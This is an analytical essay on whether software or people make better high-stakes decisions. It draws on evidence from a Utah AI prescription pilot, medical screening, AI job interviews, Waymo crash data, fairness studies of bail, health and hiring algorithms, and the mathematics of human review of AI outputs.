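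The pilot has not yet shown that patients are better off. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit, since most measurements of benefit were due in later phases. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot, which they had heard about only after it began. The state refused, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That reason applies only to phase one, which was still running seven months after the launch.

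Officials have since tightened the conditions for leaving phase one. The software originally needed 250 filled prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 in each group of medicines, under a revised agreement described in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This matters because a good record on blood-pressure pills shows little about psychiatric drugs.

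A pilot that began in October 2026 covers initial prescriptions rather than renewals. An app from Nolla Health diagnoses mild acne from a face scan and a questionnaire, then chooses from an approved list of creams and other skin treatments. Doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For up to 500 more patients, the app prescribes directly and a doctor reviews each case later. In the final stage, doctors review only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and Lund's *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (2026) differ on how often these later reviews happen. The app can move to the next stage only if it agrees with doctors 95 percent of the time, it causes no serious harm, and the state approves in writing.

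The agreement target is close to the rate Nolla already reports, which is above 96 percent. The safety target is also weaker than it sounds. If 500 patients use a treatment and none is seriously harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 in 500, by the usual statistical rule for events not yet observed. Serious reactions to acne creams are probably much rarer than that, so the app could meet the target without being any safer than a careless doctor. The pilot can detect gross failure, which is a reasonable aim for a first trial of a low-risk treatment, but it would be much too small for heart drugs.

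The state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the app may count as a medical device under federal law, and asked whether it needed federal review before the pilot started.

### Scans and diagnoses

Some of the strongest evidence on AI and medical scans comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported on about 106,000 women, half of whom had the usual screening, in which two radiologists read each scan. For the other half, software scored the scans first and sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method, with 44 percent fewer readings and almost the same rate of false alarms. The trial shows that software can safely replace one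 of two readers for most women. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial does not show how well software would work alone.

An older American trial did let software make the diagnosis. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs taken at ordinary clinics and gives a result without a specialist. Among 900 patients, it caught 87 percent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91 percent of the others. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system. The trial compared the software's results with those of an expert reading centre that had better images, so it measured how often the software was right, but not whether the eye doctors these patients would otherwise have seen were right more often.

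Most direct comparisons of software and doctors use written cases rather than real patients. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), by Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, turned 304 difficult published cases into a game in which the player asks questions and orders tests before naming the disease. Microsoft's system got up to 85.5 percent right, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20 percent. The doctors were generalists and could not consult books or colleagues the way they would in a clinic. Medical journals also publish cases because they are unusual, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary patients, for whom the main risk of an eager diagnostician is too many tests. Still, the gap on these cases is very large, and Microsoft's role in testing its own system can hardly explain it alone.

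### Job interviews

One of the largest field experiments on any of these subjects was in hiring, though it automated the interview and not the decision. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel worked with a recruitment firm that fills customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. A human recruiter always assessed the interview, looked at the applicant's score on a standard test, and decided whether to make an offer.

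Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by a person, 18 percent more likely to start work and 17 percent more likely to still be in the job a month later. The increase in offers amounts to about one more for every 100 applicants. Jabarian and Henkel calculated these rates across all applicants, including those the firm rejected, so selective labels do not distort the comparison. Recruiters had forecast that the AI interviews would produce worse hires. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally, and 78 percent of those who could choose picked the AI.

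One possible reason, based on the transcripts, is that the AI interviews drew out more of the information that matters for hiring, perhaps because the software covered the topics more reliably. Software gathered the evidence and people combined it, which is the reverse of what Dawes recommended. The experiment supports automating the collection of evidence for jobs like these, but it doesn't show that software should choose whom to hire. A month in a call centre is also a short time in which to judge whether the firm chose well.

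### Driving

Driving is the clearest case of software making decisions alone. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June of that year. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have been over the same distance on comparable roads.

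Waymo, which is both maker and operator, produced the analysis itself. Outsiders can check part of it, because US regulators require companies to report crashes involving driverless cars. Estimating the human crash rate takes more judgement, because people often fail to report minor crashes and some roads are more dangerous than others, so analysts have to adjust for both. The insurer Swiss Re provided a partial check in 2024 by looking at liability claims, which other drivers and their insurers have strong reasons to file. Its study found 92 percent fewer injury claims across 25 million miles than for human drivers, although Waymo employees were among the co-authors.

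An advantage this large would remain even if the adjustments were quite inaccurate. There is much less evidence on deaths. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so human drivers would be expected to cause only about three deaths over the distance Waymo analysed, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

Most of those miles were also on city streets, because Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in late 2025. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and paused driverless freeway rides across the country. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls. The motoring site Carscoops reported that one was for a fault Waymo could not yet fix.

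These failures do not cancel the safety record, but they show how a fleet's mistakes differ from those of human drivers. A tired driver may misread a road closure alone, but cars that run the same software can all misread it, just as every employer in the hiring example rejected the same 100 applicants. Shared software also makes mistakes easier to fix, because a correction reaches every car, and there is no equivalent way to correct a bad habit among human drivers.

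### How soon anyone learns of a mistake

Waymo's results are the most impressive of these, and driving is also unusually easy to score. A crash is obvious, it happens within seconds of the decision, and nearly everyone agrees it is bad. Other decisions give slower and less complete feedback.

| Decision | What shows whether it was right | How soon | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes | A crash, or none | Seconds | Very little |
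| Reading a breast scan | A biopsy, or a cancer that appears later | Weeks to years | Whether a cancer that doctors treated would ever have done harm |
| Setting bail | Whether the defendant comes to court | Weeks or months | What jailed defendants would have done |
| Hiring | How well the person works | Months or years | How rejected applicants would have worked |
| Ending nursing-home care | How the patient manages at home | Days or weeks | Whether patients who stayed could have left earlier |

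Feedback matters because software learns from it. A driving system can practise on millions of manoeuvres with known results, but a hiring system learns only from people who were hired. If past managers wrongly rejected a certain kind of applicant, the data contain no successful hires of that kind to correct the mistake. Operators also use feedback to find errors. Waymo's errors in the construction zone became public within days, but an employer whose software turns away good applicants may never notice, because those applicants work somewhere else.

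People also predict less accurately when they get poor feedback. In an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, 400 people recruited online read short descriptions of defendants and predicted who would reoffend. They learned the right answer after each case, which judges seldom do. They were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS, a risk tool that American courts use. Many critics took the small gap as proof that such tools are worthless. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the experiment without the feedback, and people fell further behind the algorithms.

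Waymo's 82 percent figure cannot be assumed to apply to bail or benefits. Feedback on those decisions is slow, which is a reason to collect outcomes deliberately, not to leave the decisions to people. An employer could hire a few applicants whom its software narrowly rejected and see how they do. A court could release a few low-risk defendants it would normally hold and track what happens. Without a test like these, an operator cannot know whether its software or its staff make better decisions.

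### Accurate predictions and good decisions

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) that an operator may still make bad decisions even if it does all this and its software predicts better than its staff. They use the term predictive optimization for systems that use machine learning to predict what a person will do or what will happen to them, and that base a decision about that person on the prediction. They examined eight such systems, including ones for bail, hiring and child protection, and found the same set of flaws in all of them.

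The most important flaw here is that predictions describe what happens under existing practice, which decisions then change. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) gave a well-known medical example. A model trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The pattern was real, because hospitals gave asthmatics intensive care at once. If a hospital had used the model to send low-risk patients home, it would have taken away the care that kept the asthmatics' risk low. More data from the same hospitals would have made the model more accurate about this pattern but would not have made it safer to follow.

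Relying on prediction can also narrow the choice of remedies. The bail simulation reduces missed court appearances by changing who is jailed. But some people miss court because they forget the date or misread the summons, and a more accurate model of who will miss court would not show that reminders could help them. Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah (2020) tested text-message reminders in New York City and found that they cut missed appearances by 21 percent without requiring anyone to go to jail. That is similar to Kleinberg's 24.7 percent, although the figures are not directly comparable because the people in the reminder study had received summonses for minor offences.

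The best reply comes from an earlier paper by some of the bail study's researchers. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two people thinking about rain. One is facing a drought and considering a rain dance, and needs to know whether dancing causes rain. The other sees clouds and needs only a good forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella, because the umbrella won't affect the weather. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many official decisions are like the one about the umbrella. Their example is hip and knee replacement, which brings months of painful recovery before any benefit. A patient who will die of something else within the year gains nothing from the operation, so a better forecast of who will die soon leads directly to a better decision.

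People who decide without software also make predictions, usually from fewer cases and with more noise. A judge who jails a defendant for fear that he will flee is acting on a forecast about an individual, and has not sent the reminder either. An objection to acting on forecasts in itself would therefore apply to judges too.

Wang and colleagues can accept much of this and still have a case, because few of the disputed decisions depend on prediction alone. Jail keeps a defendant from missing court, so the forecast matters, but he may also lose his job and become more likely to offend later because he was jailed. The bail model includes no evidence about what jail causes, so it can't be used to estimate those effects. Wang and colleagues propose that developers should have to show that acting on a system's predictions does good before an operator uses it to decide about people. Waymo has evidence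 of fewer injuries, while Doctronic has so far shown mainly that its system agrees with the company's own doctors.

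## Whether automation removes prejudice or copies it

People and automated systems can both have a low error rate overall and still make most of their errors at the expense of one group. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) reviews the evidence on American courts, including an estimate that racial discrimination explains about two-thirds of the gap between the rates at which judges release Black and white defendants before trial. An automated rule does not react to a face or an accent unless its data include them, so an operator might hope to remove such prejudice by taking the judge out of the decision.

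### A decision that can be run again

Software is also easier to test for prejudice than a person is. Princeton CITP's *Algorithms can be more accountable than people*, by the computer scientist Ed Felten, compares an official and an algorithm deciding who gets a benefit. Outsiders can ask the official whether she treated a disadvantaged group fairly, but she may lie, or sincerely believe she was fair when she was not. With an algorithm, an investigator can check whether it had access to people's group membership and measure how its results differ between groups. The investigator can also change only an applicant's group and rerun the case, which isn't possible with an official because she can't forget the first application.

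Without such experiments, investigators have to infer prejudice from statistics, which can mislead them. One common test compares how often police searches of different groups find something. If searches of one group succeed less often, the police may be searching its members on weaker evidence. Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, applied this test to California police stops. It indicated discrimination against white people in a third of the state's large agencies, a result surprising enough to cast doubt on the test. Their own version also requires a difference in how often the police search each group, and it consistently indicated discrimination against racial minorities.

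Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, build a legal argument on this contrast. Machine learning uses a *trainer*, an algorithm that learns from past cases, to produce a *screener*, which scores new applicants. People decide which outcome the trainer should predict, which facts it may use and which past cases it learns from. If an employer's screener selects fewer women, an investigator with the records can test each of these choices to find out which one causes the gap, or whether the gap reflects differences that existed before anyone applied. The investigator has to run the screener, because reading the code of a complex one doesn't reveal what it will do. The law would therefore have to make employers keep the software and its training data. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder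 to detect than it is now.

Some of Felten's readers were unconvinced. One recalled that an aunt, a biology professor, had asked for a set of weights for tests and homework that would give particular students the grades she had chosen for them. Anyone could have confirmed that she applied the same weights to the whole class, but the favouritism was in how she chose them. Another reader argued that an organisation is accountable only to people with some power over it, whatever method it uses. Felten answers that companies choose secrecy and software doesn't require it. That is true, but it doesn't help a rejected applicant. Software makes decisions easier to examine for whoever holds the records, normally the maker or the operator.

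### Why leaving out race is not enough

Withholding race from the software may not remove prejudice, because other facts can stand in for race. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that American risk tools leave out race but usually include age, and Black defendants tend to be younger than white ones. Leaving out a characteristic can also hurt the group that the omission was meant to protect. For example, a tool that treats women like men with the same record may overstate the women's risk of reoffending.

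Ludwig and Mullainathan imagine a city where half of all arrests of minority residents are false and no arrests of white residents are. An algorithm without data on race has to treat every past arrest as equally informative. With that data, it can give less weight to minority defendants' arrests, which are less informative. A medical model had a similar problem with family history, which is less complete in Black patients' records. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* reports that the model underestimated Black patients' risk when it could not use race. Including race raised the Black share of the half of patients with the highest predicted risk from 66.1 to 74.4 percent. Discrimination law often discourages using race to make such corrections, because lawmakers worried about what people would do with the same information.

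The repair also depends on having a sound outcome to predict. If the algorithm in the invented city predicts rearrest and the police keep making false arrests, minority defendants will be rearrested more often, and an accurate prediction will count against them.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found racial bias in software that picks out patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3 percent of scores qualified automatically, and the software referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors for consideration.

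The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. The Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic entry, the Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for the white patients.

The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient would cost the following year, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But the health system spent $1,801 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Possible reasons for the lower spending include trouble getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and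 the way doctors treat Black patients.

To measure the damage, Obermeyer and colleagues first simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off for automatic qualification with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A real system could not make these swaps in advance, because they relied on how ill the patients turned out to be. The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's own data, changing only what each one predicted.

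| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3 percent | Share of all costs in the top 3 percent | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, so the best target depends on whether the programme exists to save money or to treat the sickest. Doctors did little to correct the original scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent who would have been if the programme had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

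The maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 percent. A later paper, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, shows that giving a model more inputs can lead to worse decisions when the target is a poor stand-in for what the operator cares about.

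Obermeyer's team could trace the disparity to the outcome the algorithm was built to predict and largely remove it, which would be much harder with thousands of doctors. Few outsiders get the access his team had. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said he hoped makers would run basic checks of this kind before a product reached patients.

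### Why measures of fairness conflict

In 2016 ProPublica examined scores from COMPAS, a tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending, in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, Black people were about half as likely as white people to have been rated low-risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of Black and white defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend. Better data would not have settled the dispute, because both sides used the same outcomes for the same defendants.

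Both were right. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows why with an equation that holds for any tool that sorts people into high and low risk.

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | Base rate | Share of the group who reoffend | 50% | 30% |
| PPV | Positive predictive value | Share of people rated high-risk who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
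| FNR | False negative rate | Share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk | 40% | 40% |
| FPR | False positive rate | Share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high-risk | 40% | 17% |

The last two columns are an invented example. Suppose each group has 1,000 members. In group A, 500 people reoffend, and the tool correctly flags 300 of them as high-risk. These 300 are 60 percent of everyone it flags, so it also flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend. In group B, 300 people reoffend, and the tool correctly flags 180 of them. These are again 60 percent of everyone it flags, so it also flags 120 of the 700 people who do not reoffend. A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, but someone who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get one in group A as in group B.

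Suppose instead that a tool had the lower false positive rate, 17 percent, in both groups and still missed 40 percent of reoffenders in each. A high-risk rating would then mean a 78 percent chance of reoffending in group A and 60 percent in group B. A judge who read the rating the same way for everyone would treat group B too harshly. Unless the two groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect, no tool can make its ratings equally reliable for both groups and also equalise both error rates.

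In the Broward County data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended within two years. Policing may account for some of that gap, since reoffending is recorded only when somebody detects it. Raising the cut-off for a high-risk rating did not remove the imbalance in errors. Replacing COMPAS with a judge would not remove it either because, as Ludwig and Mullainathan point out, the conflict applies to human predictions too. It is harder to see in judges' predictions because judges rarely write them down.

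Which measure to use depends on what the rating is for. If it sends people to jail, a false positive is someone locked up for a crime they would not have committed, and ProPublica's measure captures that harm. But Chouldechova notes that some tools direct help to high-risk offenders, in which case someone wrongly rated high-risk gets extra support. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) propose a test of whether decisions by people or software leave members of one group better off than similarly qualified members of another, whatever the decision-maker intended. The test still requires agreement on how to measure similarity. In the health case, two patients with similar costs could differ greatly in how ill they were.

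### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

Amsterdam tried to build a fraud-detection model that would avoid these problems. Dutch officials had good reason to be careful after a childcare benefits scandal brought down the government in 2021. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also describes a Rotterdam model that ranked welfare recipients partly on their clothing and fluency in Dutch. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

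Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, flagged applications for social assistance that it assessed as needing investigation. The City of Amsterdam says in the national register of algorithms that the model used 15 data points and that an employee checked the result. The data included family composition, income, assets and earlier claims, according to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*. The city consulted experts, tested for disparities between groups and asked for the views of people the system would affect. An account republished by the Pulitzer Center says the city followed more or less every recommendation for ethical AI.

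The first version of Amsterdam's welfare AI still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens, so the team changed the weight it gave to different training cases. The city tried the revised model on real applications from April to July 2023. Disparities between groups persisted, including one against women, and the city dropped the model after concluding that it was still not both fair and effective (Rainforest Journalism Fund, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, 2025).

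Reweighting can balance a model's errors on past cases, but new applicants may differ from the old ones in ways nobody anticipated. Records of past investigations also cover only people whom officials chose to investigate, which is known as the selective labels problem. However, the pilot revealed the failure before the city adopted the model for regular use. Dropping the model left caseworkers to choose whom to investigate. They may also suspect some groups more than others, and they seldom face a comparable test.

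### Audits of hiring

Hiring allows a more direct comparison, because researchers have tested employers and language models in much the same way, using fictitious applications that differ only in the name. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 CVs. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022).

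In audits of language models, researchers prompt a model to assess job applicants in place of an employer. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (Jiafu An and colleagues, 2025) had five widely used models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names for entry-level jobs. *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (David Rozado, 2025) asked 22 models to choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and then swapped the names. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, 2025) added details to the prompts that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent.

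| Audit | Who decided | Effect of the name |
|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | Employers | 9.7% of CVs with white-sounding names got a callback, against 6.5% with Black-sounding names |
| Kline and colleagues | Employers | Black-sounding names got about 2 percentage points fewer replies, from a rate of about 25% |
| An and colleagues | Language models | Women scored higher and Black men lower, enough to change hiring chances by 1 to 3 percentage points |
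| Rozado | Language models | The model chose the woman in 57% of pairs |
| Karvonen and Marks | Language models | Interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates |

The effects are roughly the same size for people and software, but they differ in direction. Models that simply copied past employers would favour white applicants, but in the most realistic of these audits the models favoured Black applicants. Developers may have overcorrected when trying to train prejudice out of their models, though none of these results proves that. The comparison is also imperfect, because the employers were making real decisions about whom to contact, while the models were answering researchers' prompts, and An and colleagues had to assume a hiring threshold to convert scores into probabilities.

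Averages also don't show how the harm is spread across companies. In the study by Kline and colleagues, the fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for about half of the replies that Black applicants lost.

Some of the models' preferences have no obvious human precedent. The models Rozado tested picked the first CV in the prompt more than 60 percent of the time, and the order mattered more than the applicant's sex. In the simulations in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Jiannan Xu and colleagues, 2025), applicants who wrote their CVs with the same model the employer used were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. An audit that checks only race and sex would miss both effects.

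Bias is easier to correct in software than in people, though not always easy. Telling language models not to discriminate worked in simple tests, but Karvonen and Marks found that it failed once the prompt included realistic details. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of the bias. Karvonen and Marks then found the patterns inside the models that correspond to race and sex and neutralised them, which usually reduced the differences to under 1 percent. This can't be done with human recruiters, and Ludwig and Mullainathan observe that two decades of well-publicised audits have done little to change how employers respond to applicants' names.

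Researchers can cheaply repeat these audits on newer public models, but they usually can't test the prompts, settings and extra software that a particular employer uses. Applicants who suspect that an employer's system is biased may have to sue to find out, as some have done with the hiring-software company Workday.

### What a fair algorithm leaves undecided

A hiring tool could pass every one of these audits and still be worthless. For example, one that rejected people by lottery would show no group disparity. Narayanan complains that makers of hiring software advertise the bias audits their products have passed but, as far as he knows, have not let independent researchers check whether the products predict job performance. When journalists tested a video-interview tool called Retorio, it gave the same recording a much higher score after they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. Employers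 also use such tools mostly for low-paid work, so the tools mostly assess poorer applicants, a disparity that measuring fairness within a single system would not reveal.

Narayanan argues that a system's statistical fairness is a poor guide to what happens to people, and Kentucky's experience with bail scores supports this. After the state introduced the scores, release rates rose more for white defendants than for Black defendants statewide, although the increases were similar within each county. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their practices more than judges in racially mixed cities, which testing the scores alone would not have revealed. Narayanan also asks whether the use of COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial gap. Courts would still have been jailing people for crimes they had not yet committed, and some people object to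 that whatever the error rates are.

The health-care study is good evidence against the stronger form of this argument. A statistical test exposed a real harm, and changing one element of the software removed most of the disparity in the scores. Narayanan accepts that such cases exist but thinks they are few. He would rely more on explanations and appeals, which could not have revealed this problem. A Black patient whose score fell just short had no way of knowing that a healthier white patient had qualified, because the disparity was visible only across thousands of cases. But the researchers found it by comparing scores with patients' health. If they had tested the software only against cost, which it was designed to predict, they would have found almost nothing wrong.

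Both sides can also cite New York City, which adopted a new bail tool in 2019. The old tool had recommended release for 32 percent of Black defendants and 41 percent of white ones. The new one, which a research centre run by Ludwig and Mullainathan helped to build, recommended it for about 84 percent of each group. This supports their earlier simulation, in which an algorithm could limit racial disparity and keep most of its advantage over judges. But judges still made the decisions, and they released white defendants at a rate 3 percentage points higher than Black defendants. As Narayanan would expect, equal recommendations did not produce equal treatment. They did make it possible to trace the remaining gap, which appeared only when judges departed from the tool's recommendations.

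## What a human reviewer adds and what the review costs

In New York, the racial gap that remained under the new bail tool came from judges who departed from its recommendations. Such departures can also protect people from the software's mistakes, which is the main reason operators keep a reviewer and lawmakers often require one. A reviewer makes decisions more accurate only if they correct more errors than they introduce.

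### The arithmetic of review

Let *e* be the share of cases that the system gets wrong. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors, but also overrides a share *f* of the system's right answers and so spoils them. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

Suppose a system errs in 10 percent of cases, and a reviewer corrects 40 percent of its errors but changes 5 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. In every 100 cases, the reviewer fixes 4 errors and adds 4.5 on average, so the total rises from 10 to 10.5. The reviewer adds more errors than they fix, despite changing only a small share of right answers, because the system gives nine right answers for every wrong one.

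The table keeps the same reviewer and changes only the system.

| System's error rate | Errors fixed per 100 cases | Right answers spoiled per 100 cases | Errors after review | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to override a wrong answer than a right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 10% | 4 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 9 |
| 5% | 2 | 4.75 | 7.75 | 19 |
| 1% | 0.4 | 4.95 | 5.55 | 99 |

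The last column comes from rearranging the formula. Review helps only if *c*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. The reviewer in the example is eight times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, so review helps only if the system errs in more than one case in nine.

A better system requires a more discerning reviewer. It may also make the reviewer worse at spotting errors, because those that remain tend to be hard to see. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops whose organisers told participants that operators only use systems that are very good at their task, so the people who oversee them struggle to find the mistakes.

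### Experiments on people and software together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It pools 106 experiments that each measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well the two did together. The 370 resulting comparisons are expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23), but better than people alone (*g* = 0.64).

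Adding software to a person usually helped, and when people were better alone than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). But when the AI was better alone, adding a person usually made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54).

Two of the pooled tasks show the difference. In both, the AI alone was right in 73 percent of cases. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time on their own and 69 percent with the AI, which is four points lower than the AI alone. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81 percent of the time on their own and 90 percent with the AI, which is 17 points higher than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the software.

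These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and AI has improved greatly since. If the pattern still holds, software now outperforms people at more tasks, and a reviewer lowers accuracy in more of them. A later experiment on detecting lies, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), fits this pattern. People saw the output of a model that was right 90 percent of the time, along with information about its accuracy and confidence, yet they were right only 76 percent of the time. They must have replaced at least 14 correct answers with wrong ones in every 100 cases.

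The experiments may still understate how well reviewers can do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers used by Vaccaro and colleagues. Typically, a participant judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice or learning which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included any condition with that feedback. When people received both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers, people and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.3, though the plausible range includes zero). With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse (*g* = −0.31). Berger and colleagues stress that these are correlations, because none of the papers assigned feedback at random.

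In a 2019 experiment, just before the period these reviews cover, people randomly assigned to receive feedback made worse forecasts. For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen recruited nearly 1,900 people online to forecast either whether defendants would break the terms of their release or whether borrowers would default. Each person judged 40 real cases. Each forecast scored 1 minus its squared error, so a perfect forecast scored 1.

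| How people made the forecast | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| After seeing the tool's forecast | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Alone first, then again after seeing the tool's forecast | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| After seeing the tool's forecast, and learning the outcome of each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| The tool alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People who learned the outcomes drifted towards forecasts of 0 and 100 percent. They seem to have thought they should have been certain of each result, even when the best possible forecast may have been 30 percent. People can learn to identify a bird in a photograph because there is a right answer, but whether a defendant turns up in court depends partly on chance, so people can learn little from a single outcome. Reviewers of forecasts probably need feedback on groups of similar cases.

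Participants in Green and Chen's experiment were poor judges of when to trust the tool. No matter how the forecasts were presented, they could not reliably tell how accurate they or the tool had been. With one exception, they did not rely on the tool more where it was more accurate. When the tool's forecast of risk was higher than people's unaided forecasts, participants who simply saw it moved about half of the way towards it for Black defendants but 12 percent of the way for white ones. Asking people to commit to their own forecast first cut this gap by about four-fifths and produced the most accurate forecasts of any arrangement that involved a person. An operator can easily copy this step, but it gives up most of the time that the software saves.

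### Bail judges who overrode a tool

Those participants were amateurs who had only a short profile to work from. Judges know more, and *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measures whether the extra information helps. Sunstein's statement that the best 10 percent of judges beat an algorithm is based on this paper. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard between 2016 and 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. A points-based tool scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 percent of its release recommendations and 54 percent of its detention recommendations.

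A judge may override a tool because she is more lenient than its designers, or because she disagrees about who is dangerous. Only the second kind of override tests her skill at prediction, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they set the tool's cut-off so that it would also have released 80. They then asked which group of 80 had more misconduct, meaning more people who missed court or were arrested again before trial.

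The selective labels problem arises here too, because the 80 people the tool would release include some the judge had jailed. Like the New York study, Angelova and colleagues addressed this by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Among defendants below a given risk score, some judges released three-quarters and others nearly everybody. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people released, then extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone below that score. The misconduct rate at that point is an estimate for everyone the tool would release, including those a particular judge jailed.

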